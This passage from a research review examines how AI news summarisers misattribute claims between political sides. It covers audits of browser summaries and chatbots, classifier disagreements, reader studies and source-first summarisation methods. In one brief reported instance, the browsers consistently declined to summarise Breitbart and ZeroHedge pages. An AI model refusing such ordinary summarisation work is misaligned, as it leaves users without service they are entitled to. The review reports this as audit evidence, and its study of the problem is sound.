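| LGBTQ+ rights | −2.98 | −2.83 | −1.87 | −0.53 | −2.05 |

Eighteen of the 20 scores are negative, which is unlikely to be chance, but the effect is small. On average, the classifiers were right 55.5% of the time for Democratic summaries and 58.0% for Republican ones, so in most cases they barely distinguished partisan summaries from ordinary ones.

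It is also unclear whether the lean means that the ordinary summaries are biased. The score would be negative even if the ordinary summaries were neutral, provided the models wrote mild Democratic summaries and turned the Republican ones into caricatures. The articles may also lean left, in which case a faithful summary should too. Vijay and colleagues didn't compare the slant of the summaries with that of the articles, so their test can't distinguish a biased summary from an accurate summary of a biased source.

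They also report that the models share much of their partisan vocabulary, with an average overlap of 55% for Democratic words and 52% for Republican ones. These averages include each model's overlap with itself. Between different models, the average overlap was 40.5% for Democratic words and 36.7% for Republican ones.

### Which topics are worst?

Relative to how common each topic was, Wang and colleagues found the most unsupported sentences in articles about presidential politics, presidential elections, healthcare, immigration and gun control. Healthcare and guns also have the strongest average lean in the table above, but lean measures similarity to a partisan version rather than unsupported content, so the two results agree less than they seem to. The ranking also changes with the model, as guns are the most Democratic-leaning topic for PaLM 2 and the most Republican-leaning for Vicuna.

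Most models in FairNews preserved sentiment towards people and organisations somewhat less well for political events than for other news, but their shares of left, center and right were slightly more equal. Contested political topics may well be harder than others, plausibly because facts change rapidly and coverage conflicts, as Wang and colleagues suggest. None of this shows on which topics a model is most likely to credit a claim to the wrong side.

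### Three classifiers, three directions

Different ways of measuring models' political lean don't roughly agree, which suggests that models have no strong and consistent lean. Huang and colleagues had 13 models summarise equal numbers of left, center and right articles, then classified the sentences in the summaries. Ten models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning sentences. Gemma 3 27B had the largest share on the right, at 66%, and Qwen2.5 1.5B had the largest on the left, at 54%. Between 4% and 22% of sentences counted as centrist, depending on the model.

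Kennedy and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They had nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, summarise 1,000 articles under four instructions: to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary. When a label did not match the instruction, it was usually "center". Qwen3 14B's summaries received the matching label only 12% of the time when it was told to lean left and 7% when it was told to lean right.

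All three studies include versions of Llama 3 8B. One classifier labelled 64% of Llama's unsupported sentences as left-leaning, while another labelled 54% of the sentences in Llama's summaries as right-leaning. In the third study, Gemini 3 Pro labelled only 7% of Llama's summaries as right-leaning, even when Llama was instructed to lean right. The tasks differ, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the choice of classifier probably matters at least as much as the model.

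Gemini 3 Pro is not a reliable judge of slant either. When it labelled whole articles, it agreed with AllSides about 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Summaries meant to be faithful kept the article's label in at most 44% of cases, but it is impossible to tell whether the others lost the article's slant or Gemini failed to recognise it.

Models in this study followed instructions to lean left more successfully than instructions to lean right, which matters for two-sided summaries like those The Flip Side publishes. GPT-5 succeeded 89% of the time for the left and about 60% for the right. Even Grok 4, the most successful model, had a gap, with 95% for the left and 83% for the right. If Gemini 3 Pro judged both sides equally well, readers of such summaries would get a clear account of the left and a milder one of the right. Reassuringly, models told to take one side rarely produced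 a summary that was labelled as the other side's. This is some of the only evidence that newer models don't swap the two sides entirely, though the test would miss a single swapped claim.

Studies that don't classify sentences also give mixed results. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets, and compared the summaries with left-leaning and right-leaning reports of the same events. The better summaries were closer to the left-leaning reports. That would be a bias only if the centrist reports were not already closer to them. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) audited deployed products and reached the favourable conclusion in its title. In the German and Dutch tests, the gaps between parties depended more on the model and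 the particular party than on whether the party was left or right.

The most relevant evidence that errors lean in one political direction still comes from the European Parliament debates, because that test doesn't need a classifier for political slant. The summaries in that test were biased against members on the right, mainly by omission.

A left-leaning or right-leaning sentence is not the same as a claim on the wrong side. Suppose a model reads a conservative article in favour of a Republican health bill, and consider three invented sentences that it might write:

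- "The bill will leave millions uninsured."
- "Democrats argue that the bill will leave millions uninsured."
- "Republicans argue that the bill will leave millions uninsured."

A classifier of political slant would probably label all three as left, but only the third credits a claim to the wrong side. The first states a disputed prediction as fact, and the second is correct if the article quotes Democrats saying so.

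## What do readers meet in deployed news summarisers?

Deployed news summarisers add a search engine, a hidden prompt or a live web page to the language model, so they may not behave like models in controlled tests. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that an average of 20% of survey respondents in nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week.

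Two large audits have tested deployed news summarisers, and their main results seem to conflict. In one, news articles supported about 83% of the sentences in browser summaries. In the other, 45% of chatbot answers about the news had at least one significant problem. Both audits found claims credited to the wrong person, but neither counted claims credited to the wrong political side.

### Summaries in three browsers

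In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary functions of three browsers, Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Comet (from the AI company Perplexity). They sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American outlets, five on the left, five in the center and five on the right. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article and generated a summary with the browser's default function. All three browsers returned valid summaries for 13,777 articles, or 41,331 summaries in total.

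The outlets range from MSNBC to Fox News and One America News. Xia and colleagues also considered Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but dropped them because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages.

GPT-5.5 split each summary into standalone sentences and compared them with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 14.7%.

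| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

Edge was the most accurate on average, but Comet produced more error-free summaries because its errors were concentrated in fewer summaries. Among summaries with at least one unsupported sentence, the average share of unsupported sentences was about 29% for Comet and 16% for Edge.

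Accuracy hardly depended on politics. No browser did significantly better for outlets of one leaning, and the averages for 19 topics ranged from 80.7% (guns) to 85.7% (courts). Guns were also among the worst topics in Wang and colleagues' controlled test, but the gap here is small. The three outlets with the least accurate summaries were Fox News and One America News on the right and the Guardian on the left.

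Each summary covered a single article, so a browser could mix up the people quoted in it but could not take an opponent's claim from another article.

### Did the check keep "critics say"?

Splitting a summary into sentences can itself remove attributions. If the splitting step turns "Critics say the law is unconstitutional" into "The law is unconstitutional", nobody can tell from the result which version the summary contained. To guard against this, Xia and colleagues told the model to "preserve attribution, hedging, and specifics", and a human annotator judged 204 of 206 resulting sentences accurate.

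The next step was weaker. Before judging a sentence, GPT-5.5 had to remove any reference to the article's author or outlet. This makes sense for phrases like "CNN reports", but the author of an opinion column usually holds the claims in it. "The columnist argues that tariffs are a tax on the poor" and "Tariffs are a tax on the poor" would both pass, because removing the reference to the columnist leaves the same claim to check.

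The prompt also had no instructions for summaries that omit the name of someone the article quotes. Suppose an article quotes a senator saying that a bill will raise insurance premiums, and the summary includes the claim without attributing it to anyone. A strict judge would call the claim unverifiable, since the article supports only that the senator said it. A lenient judge would find the claim in the article and call it supported. The audit's list of error types has no category for such cases, so it can't show how often browsers omit attributions.

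Xia and colleagues had a classifier that could score how well a text names its sources, but they left that score out because summaries attribute claims to the article they condense. Attributing a claim to an article doesn't tell readers who holds it. One MSNBC article discussed in 20 paragraphs, with quotes from both sides, whether Americans would receive "dividend checks" from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. The summaries opened bluntly, for example by saying that the article "explains" that the payments are almost certainly not going to happen. They gave readers the article's conclusion without showing that the people quoted in it disagree.

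### The most common error

The audit is better at detecting claims credited to the wrong person. An annotator classified the errors in 880 sentences from 90 summaries, three for each of 30 articles.

| Type of error | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Total | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution error | 11 | 40 | 51 | 31% |
| Overclaiming or overinterpretation | 0 | 37 | 37 | 23% |
| Inaccurate wording | 6 | 21 | 27 | 17% |
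| Material from elsewhere on the web page | 0 | 19 | 19 | 12% |
| Added context that is accurate | 0 | 19 | 19 | 12% |
| Made-up claim | 1 | 8 | 9 | 6% |
| Correction of a mistake in the article | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1% |

Attribution errors were the largest group and affected 5.8% of sentences. The summaries averaged ten sentences, so there was roughly one attribution error for every two summaries.

These errors often arose when a browser merged several people's statements to save space. The summary might then attribute each person's claims to all of them. In one case, a rights advocate had predicted that around 200 immigration agents would begin raids in Chicago before dawn. Local officials had said only that they expected raids in several cities, but the summary credited them with the advocate's details.

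Xia and colleagues rank attribution errors as less serious than inaccurate wording. That seems fair for the Chicago example, but merging does more harm when the speakers are opponents. If an article said that Democrats called a bill cruel and Republicans called it expensive, the summary "Both parties called the bill cruel and expensive" would attribute to each party a criticism that only the other made.

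The audit does not report how many of the 51 errors attributed a claim to the wrong political side. Some did not concern opinions, such as one about who had written a book. The 5.8% is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on how often these summaries attribute claims to the wrong side, and it comes from only 30 articles.

### Softer praise for Republicans

Xia and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 label each article and summary as favourable, neutral or hostile towards each party. The table gives the share of partisan articles whose summaries were more neutral than the articles.

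| Articles | Number | Average | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% | 24% | 24% | 20% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% | 37% | 33% | 30% |

All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them, but toned down praise and criticism of Democrats about equally often. Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries to find out why. They concluded that articles often convey praise through emphasis and choice of quotations, which a summary easily loses, whereas criticism is more often the substance of the article, so summaries tend to keep it.

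If that were the only explanation, we would expect a similar gap for Democrats. Xia and colleagues add that criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in articles that mainly praise Republicans, so summaries are more likely to drop it. In support, 27% of the articles hostile to Democrats were also favourable to Republicans, but only 14% of those hostile to Republicans were favourable to Democrats. Together, the two explanations fit the averages reasonably well, but they rest on few articles.

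Labelling mistakes may also have contributed. GPT-5.2's labels for attitudes towards Republicans matched a human's 82% of the time. Suppose it wrongly labelled 175 neutral articles as favourable to Republicans and another 175 as hostile. These would make up 21% of the small favourable group but only 4% of the much larger hostile group. Most of the mislabelled articles would then seem to have become more neutral, although nothing had changed. This can't be the whole explanation either, because such mistakes would also produce a gap for Democrats.

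None of these explanations accounts for the difference between browsers, because all three summarised the same articles. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two about equally. Comet wrote that one article "argues" that blaming Trump for something is misleading, while Edge wrote that it "discusses whether" Trump was responsible and only then mentioned the argument. Edge also introduced its summary as "neutral" instead of "concise" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may really be biased here, which seems right.

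Edge's version makes the author sound less committed to the argument, though it doesn't credit it to anyone else, so a reader who wants to know what the right argues sees the argument stated less strongly.

The outlet's leaning seems to matter too. Right-leaning articles received more neutral summaries 62% of the time if they appeared in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% in centrist ones. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received summaries slanted to the right and 1% received summaries slanted to the left. A model that associates Fox News with conservative language would produce this pattern, much as a party prior would. But the pattern could also come from labelling mistakes, or from real differences between the articles that the labels are too coarse to show. Summarising the same articles without the outlet's name would help to distinguish these explanations.

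### Chatbots that answer questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the other large audit with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They used the assistants in late May and early June 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash.

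Each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The journalists found a significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 answers they rated, and an issue of some kind in 81%.

The 45% figure is a poor measure of how often assistants misstate who holds which view, because sourcing problems were the largest category. That category covers missing links, links to pages that do not contain the claim, and unverifiable statements such as "according to Radio France". Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants.

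| Category | Share with a significant issue | Does it cover views credited to the wrong holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | Mostly not, except where an answer wrongly names a broadcaster as the source |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% | Partly |
| Missing context | 14% | No |
| Opinion and fact | 6% | Yes, together with opinions stated as fact |
| Added opinion | 6% of answers that referred to the broadcaster's content | Partly, since readers may take the opinion for the broadcaster's |
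| Direct quotes | 12% of answers with quotes | Yes, together with altered and invented quotes |

The opinion and fact category is the most relevant. The journalists checked whether each answer made clear what was opinion and credited opinions to the right people. The 6% rate combines attribution loss with wrong attribution, and the EBU figures do not separate the two. The rate ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another, though some of that range may reflect differences in language or in how strictly the journalists judged.

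The published examples show both missing and incorrect attribution. Asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, though several economists had disputed it. Asked what NATO does, it presented a Czech politician's praise of the alliance, made in an interview, as fact. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair", but his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, said this. Both belonged to the same government, so a summary that named only the political side would still have been correct.

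In a more troubling kind of error, AI assistants attributed views to news organisations that had only reported them. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" believed Orbán had undermined democratic institutions, but SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, had not criticised him. Copilot credited a finding about climate change and the Los Angeles fires to the German broadcaster ZDF instead of the researcher who had made it. Readers of such answers could easily conclude that a broadcaster had taken a political side.

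The instruction to use a particular broadcaster's reporting may have encouraged some of this. The EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. People who ask the same question without the instruction might see fewer such false references.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own results had improved by the second round. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and problems with opinion and fact fell from 12% to 3%. The comparison is rough, because the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the questions changed.

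The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later edition seems to have appeared. It still relied on the 2025 figures when it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures describe products that are now a year and a half old.

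### Why the two audits differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the audits arises because Xia and colleagues report the share of correct sentences, while the EBU reports the share of answers with a problem. A ten-sentence summary with one bad sentence would score 90% by the first method and count as faulty by the second. If each sentence independently had an 82.8% chance of being correct, only about 15% of ten-sentence summaries would have no errors (0.828^10).

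Averaged over the three browsers, 26.5% of summaries had no unsupported sentences. Nearly three-quarters had at least one, which is not far from the 81% of chatbot answers that had some kind of issue. The faults are not equivalent, because the browser audit also counts harmless additions such as accurate background.

The tasks also differed. A browser summarises the page already open, whereas the chatbots had to find sources, choose among them and combine them. Many of their worst mistakes came from that extra work. For example, several chatbots named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article as evidence that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way.

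The two studies also judged accuracy differently. GPT-5.5 checked sentences only against the article, so a summary that repeated an article's mistake would pass. The EBU's journalists could use what they knew about the story, and they penalised missing context, which the browser audit does not measure. They also worked for organisations whose content the assistants use, so they may have been especially alert to errors that damaged their employers' reputations.

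The browser summaries were also about nine months newer. The audits can't show how much of the difference comes from better models, because no product was tested in both under the same conditions.

In the browser audit, 5.8% of sentences had an attribution error, counting even trivial ones, while 6% of chatbot answers had a significant issue with opinion and fact. These two attribution results are close mostly by coincidence, since one is measured per sentence and the other per answer, and they count errors of different severity.

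### Products that print each side's view

Neither audit covered products designed to show readers several political perspectives. Ground News, one such product, is a news aggregator that groups articles about the same event by their outlets' rated political leaning and summarises how the left, centre and right cover it. These summaries describe what outlets publish, which is not always what people on each side believe.

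In March 2025, the Los Angeles Times introduced "Insights", a feature that used AI to label the political leaning of opinion pieces, summarise their arguments and add opposing views. It almost immediately caused a dispute over a column by Gustavo Arellano about the Ku Klux Klan in 1920s Anaheim, California. One of the opposing views it added was that some local histories had presented the Klan more as white Protestants' response to social change than as a movement driven by hate. Critics accused the newspaper of playing down the Klan, and it removed the feature from the column. Arellano said the AI was right that local people had minimised the Klan.

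If he was right, the text had correctly, though vaguely, said who held the view, so it had not put a claim on the wrong side. The problem was the heading, which presented the view as a counterpart to the columnist's own. A feature that must supply an opposing view for every column will sometimes report one that hardly anyone defends. Checking each claim against its source would not catch this problem.

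### Effects on readers

Surveys suggest that many readers would not notice a wrong attribution. In BBC research cited by the EBU, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Americans who get news from chatbots are more doubtful. A third find it hard to tell what is true in that news and 24% find it easy, according to Pew Research Center's *Study AI assistants often misrepresent news content*. Checking is slow even for professionals, and some of the EBU's journalists needed hours to work through a single answer.

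Experiments on how AI rewording affects readers have dealt with tone, not attribution. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, showed 179 American Republicans ten opinion headlines from the liberal outlet MSNBC. Some headlines were unchanged, and in others a language model had replaced emotive words with milder ones. The change had no effect on how much readers trusted the headlines, whether they thought they were getting the whole story, or whether they were willing to consider the view presented.

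In a second experiment, a model changed the headlines' framing as well as their wording. Conservatives rated the new versions as more trustworthy and complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against them. The researchers also asked six language models to simulate the participants. For the first experiment, all six predicted a clear effect that real readers did not show, so simulated readers are a poor substitute for them in this kind of research.

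These results raise a concern about browser summaries, which remove much of the anger from political articles. If softer framing makes readers more willing to trust the other side's articles, it may also make them less likely to question a misattributed claim. This is speculation, because the headlines in the experiments contained no misattributed views and were far shorter than a summary.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often summaries by four older models, including GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3, differed in sentiment from the original text. The sentiment differed in 21.9% of cases overall and about 24% for news interviews. Despite its title, the study did not test users. Its assumption that such changes influence readers comes from earlier psychology research.

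None of this research tested what people believe about the other side after reading a misattributed summary. Xia and colleagues measured only the texts and list effects on readers as future work. In a simple, direct experiment, researchers could show one group a correct summary and another the same summary with one claim moved to the wrong party, then ask both groups what each party's supporters think. Since Americans already misjudge how varied their opponents' views are, it would be worth including both believable and absurd swaps, and repeating the questions a week later.

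## Which methods keep claims with their holders?

The simplest way to stop a model from crediting one side's claims to the other is to show it only one side's texts at a time. When Deas and McKeown did this with PoliSum, faithfulness scores rose a lot for the weaker models and only slightly for GPT-4o, which already kept the two sides' claims separate. Errors can still occur, because a columnist may quote an opponent and the model may invent a claim or supply one from memory. Researchers have also tried to get better drafts from the same model, and to record each claim's source before the model writes.

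### Better drafts from a small model

Ri and colleagues compared six ways of getting Llama 3.1 8B to summarise each side in one sentence. The prompt contained both sides' passages under the headings "Left" and "Right". The baseline simply instructed the model to summarise one side.

- Self-refinement: the model writes a summary, criticises it and rewrites it, three times over.
- Debate: three copies of the model each write a summary, read the others' versions and revise their own, for three rounds.
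- Attention steering: a change to the model's internal calculations gives more weight to the passages from the intended side, wherever they stand in the prompt.
- Best of nine: the model writes nine summaries, an LLM judge (Qwen2.5 14B) scores each for coverage and faithfulness, and the highest-scoring one wins.
- Preference training: the model writes several summaries of each training text, the same judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind that scored well.

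The training method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It takes pairs of summaries of the same text and adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

- Loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(*a*) ÷ *p*₀(*a*)) − log(*p*(*b*) ÷ *p*₀(*b*))])

Here *a* is the summary that the judge preferred and *b* is the other. *p* is the probability of a summary under the model in training, and *p*₀ is its probability under the original model. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as *a* becomes more likely and *b* less likely than they were under the original model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original, and Ri and colleagues used 0.1. Nothing in the formula refers to sides or holders, so the model learns whatever the judge rewards.

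When political science students checked the summaries, average faithfulness was 0.642 with the plain instruction, 0.673 with the best of nine and 0.724 after training. Coverage rose in the same order, from 0.347 to 0.410 to 0.437. The table gives the average number of key points per summary.

| Method | Supported | Unsupported | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 1.338 | 0.765 | 3.059 |
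| Self-refinement | 1.412 | 0.794 | 2.912 |
| Debate | 1.368 | 0.735 | 2.971 |
| Attention steering | 1.206 | 0.706 | 3.235 |
| Best of nine | 1.544 | 0.735 | 2.882 |
| Preference training | 1.721 | 0.618 | 2.500 |

Picking the best of nine drafts raised faithfulness, mainly because the chosen summaries contained more supported points. The number of unsupported points hardly fell, so a reader would still see nearly as many false attributions as before.

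The judge probably explains this. In the earlier test of metrics, Qwen's faithfulness score picked the more faithful of two summaries only 52% of the time, but the one with better coverage 67% of the time. A judge like that will mostly select summaries with better coverage, even when told to pick faithful ones.

Training reduced the unsupported points by 19%, but the evidence from the students is weak. All the averages in the table are multiples of 1/68, which suggests that they come from 68 summaries per method. If so, the total fell from 52 unsupported points to 42. The difference is 0.15 points per summary, and its standard error would be about 0.14 if the two sets of counts were independent, so it could easily be chance. AlignScore, which was not used to choose the drafts, gives some further support, as it rose by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

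More discussion improved coverage but not faithfulness, as measured by AlignScore. Ri and colleagues tried up to nine copies of the model, up to nine rounds of debate and up to 18 rounds of self-refinement. The result is plausible for a model of this size, since a model that misreads a passage while writing may well misread it again while checking.

As with the baseline, nobody sorted the unsupported points into swapped and invented ones, so the drop from 0.765 to 0.618 doesn't show whether the model attributed fewer claims to the wrong side. The sample summaries do contain some likely swaps, such as in their descriptions of the right's view of Joe Biden's plan to forgive student loans. With the plain instruction, the model wrote that the right considers the plan a "Band-Aid solution" that mostly benefits people earning less than $75,000. After debate, it wrote that the right considers the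 plan "a reasonable measure to help lower-income individuals", and after self-refinement, "not a giveaway to the elite". These sound like the left's defence of the plan, although a conservative columnist may have conceded the point about incomes. Even the trained model wrote that the plan "unfairly excludes the truly rich", which is an odd complaint for the right and may be a garbled version of the same defence.

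Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 that made many mistakes to begin with. A current frontier model would probably make fewer, and a judge would need to be much better than Qwen2.5 14B to find them.

### Choosing the source before writing the sentence

Most systems that cite sources write each sentence and its citation together, or add the citation afterwards. A source-first method selects the evidence before writing, then builds each sentence from material whose source is already recorded.

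In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues had an early version of Gemini first copy out, word for word, the parts of the articles worth using. A program discarded any extract it couldn't find in the articles. The model then grouped the extracts, one group per sentence, and wrote each sentence from its own group, which became the sentence's citation.

When the system answered questions, human raters found that its citations fully supported 94.4% of its sentences, compared with 87.6% for a method that cites whole documents. When it summarised several news articles, its citations fully supported 79.9% of sentences, compared with 89.3% for the whole-document method. A whole article supports more than a short extract does. Of the sentences without full support, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence of the article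 or the next one. The short extracts also cut the time needed to check a summary from 47 seconds to 22.

*Attributable by Construction*, which used Claude Opus 4.8, goes a step further by working with claims instead of extracts:

1. The model splits each article into separate claims and copies the words that support each one. A program finds those words in the article, and drops the claim if they aren't there.
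2. The system merges claims from different articles if each implies the other, and marks pairs that contradict each other.
3. It selects the claims that are most important, best supported and least repetitive.
4. The model writes the summary from these claims and ends every sentence with their labels, which lead back to the exact words in the articles.
5. Another model checks whether those words support the sentence and every fact in it. A sentence that fails gets up to two repairs, and the system deletes it if they don't work.

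Human annotators judged 89% of the resulting claims fully supported by the cited text, compared with 82% for Attribute First and 68% for a model that wrote and cited in one step. Each summary cost about eight times as much as an ordinary one and took 75 seconds instead of 10.

In a variant where the model wrote from the same claims but got its citations afterwards, citation precision fell only from 84% to 79%, so choosing the source first was not the main reason for the accuracy. However, 11% of the sentences in that variant had no citation. Writing from labelled claims guarantees that every sentence has a citation, though the cited source may not support the sentence.

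The most relevant result comes from 245 news stories on which articles disagree, for instance about how many people died. The system reported 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 18% for the ordinary model. It credited each version to the right source with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for Attribute First. It is unclear what the 73% is a share of, because a conflict counted as reported only if the summary gave both versions and credited each to an article that contained it. These are factual disagreements between articles, and claims in a dispute between political camps may be easier or harder to attribute correctly.

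One of the paper's examples comes close to a political dispute because it is about blame. In articles about a drug recall, the company said an impurity came from an outside supplier, while investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. The ordinary model wrote of "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier", which presents the company's defence as fact and leaves out the investigators' finding. The claim-based system recorded the two explanations as separate, contradictory claims, each with its own source.

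Other systems record the stance of each argument as well as its source. *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to answer contested questions, such as whether law school is worth it, from about ten documents. The system first plans the topics. For each topic, a "moderator" picks the relevant documents and sends a tailored question to each document's "speaker". The speaker replies with the document's arguments for yes and for no, and the system records each argument in an outline with its stance and document number. GPT-4 then writes the summary from the outline.

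Paragraphs written this way were 38% to 58% better than those of the best earlier systems at citing the documents completely and balancing the two answers. But the stance labels in the outline were only 80% accurate, so the outline put about one argument in five under the wrong answer. Even a summary that followed the outline perfectly would put those arguments on the wrong side. The staged summaries of parliamentary debates carry a similar risk, because any mistake in the notes on a speech passes into the final text.

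Selecting source sentences carefully doesn't prevent small changes in the final wording. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 paraphrased sentences that a program had extracted from the sources. Annotators compared the summaries with the source sentences that best matched them. For news articles, they saw a contradiction in 5.6% of cases, compared with 13.3% when GPT-3.5 summarised the articles directly. Yet in one paraphrase, a "likely" break-in to a computer network became "highly likely".

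### How a correct citation can accompany the wrong holder

A citation shows where a claim appears, but not who believes it. If a left-leaning columnist writes "Conservatives say woke films emptied the cinemas" and then rejects the claim, a source-first system could copy the last five words, correctly cite the column and wrongly attribute the claim to the left.

Short extracts make this mistake more likely, because they can cut off the words "Conservatives say". The human test in *Attributable by Construction* could not have caught it, because annotators saw only the cited words, not the surrounding article. The test also covered general news, where claims often don't belong to a political side.

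The system can also make mistakes when it rewrites a claim to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "they" with a name. In a sample that people checked, 12% of the claims had such an error, such as a wrong person, time or place. If "they" meant the Republicans and the system writes "the Democrats", every later step will attribute the claim to the Democrats.

The obvious remedy is to include the holder in the claim itself. Similarly, a prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tells the model to look for relationships of the form "X says Y" before it splits a sentence into claims, and to keep any quotation tied to its speaker.

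Models may not follow such an instruction reliably, since models from early 2025 did badly at matching quoted sources with their beliefs in tests by Murzaku and Rambow. Their scores for quoted sources rose by only 0.3 to 5.5 points out of 100 when a separate program identified which events in a sentence to consider, so finding the claims was not the main difficulty.

### Two short passages, step by step

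The following pipeline combines these ideas. Both passages are invented.

- Left-leaning column: "Writers earn almost nothing extra from a streaming hit, and now studios want AI to replace background actors. Conservatives say woke films emptied the cinemas. Ticket sales prove them wrong."
- Right-leaning column: "Hollywood's political lectures drove away half its audience. Still, actors are right to worry about AI."

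The first step is to label each passage's political side. An editor's judgement of the column is preferable to a rating of the whole outlet, which can mislabel an individual columnist.

In the second step, a model extracts every claim with its holder and target.

| Claim | Found in | Holder | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers earn almost nothing extra from a streaming hit. | Left column | The columnist | Studios |
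| Studios want AI to replace background actors. | Left column | The columnist | Studios |
| Woke films emptied the cinemas. | Left column | Conservatives, according to the columnist | Hollywood |
| Ticket sales prove conservatives wrong about woke films. | Left column | The columnist | Conservatives |
| Political lectures drove away half of Hollywood's audience. | Right column | The columnist | Hollywood |
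| Actors are right to worry about AI. | Right column | The columnist | None named |

The third claim should not go into the left's summary, because the columnist rejects it. It should not go into the right's summary as worded either, because it is an opponent's account of what conservatives think. The right-leaning columnist makes a similar argument but says Hollywood lost half its audience, not all of it, and the right's summary should use that version.

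In the third step, the model summarises each side from that side's own claims, without seeing the other list. It might write:

- "The left argues that studios underpay writers and want to replace actors with AI, and denies that woke films emptied the cinemas."
- "The right argues that Hollywood's political lectures drove away half its audience, but agrees that actors have reason to worry about AI."

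The word "agrees" is a small error because nothing in the right-leaning column refers to the left; "but thinks" would be safer. Writing the summaries separately makes this kind of error less likely, though a model may still add an unprompted comparison.

The fourth step is to check every claim in the summaries against both sides' texts, as in the four-outcome test, and to check that each sentence still names who holds the claim. Suppose a faulty draft said, "The left argues that woke films emptied the cinemas." A plain search would accept the sentence because those words appear in the left-leaning column, even though the columnist is denying the claim. A search limited to claims each columnist holds would find only the denial in that column and the nearest match in the right-leaning one, so the check would report a probable swap.

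This check should compare the summary with the original passages and, ideally, use a different model. If the second step had wrongly attributed the claim about woke films to the columnist, the claim list and the summary would both contain the mistake, so comparing them would not reveal it.

### Which of these steps have been tested?

Researchers have tested most of the steps separately, with mixed results. The third step has the most direct support, from the PoliSum experiment that gave models one side's passages at a time, but those models read whole passages, not lists of claims sorted by holder. The small gain suggests that, for a model as good as GPT-4o, separate inputs are an easy precaution rather than a major improvement.

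The first step is safest when people do it, because even the best models often disagreed with AllSides' labels. Judging by the published evidence, identifying who holds each claim is the weakest step. For the fourth step, researchers have tested tools that check a claim against a text, but they apparently haven't tested the full comparison with both sides.

No published study seems to have run all four steps on political articles and counted the swapped claims. There is a strong case for recording the holder when columnists quote their opponents, because later steps can't recover a speaker that the system has already dropped. But every added step can introduce errors. Running the pipeline on PoliSum with and without the holder column would show whether recording the holder prevents more wrong attributions than it causes.
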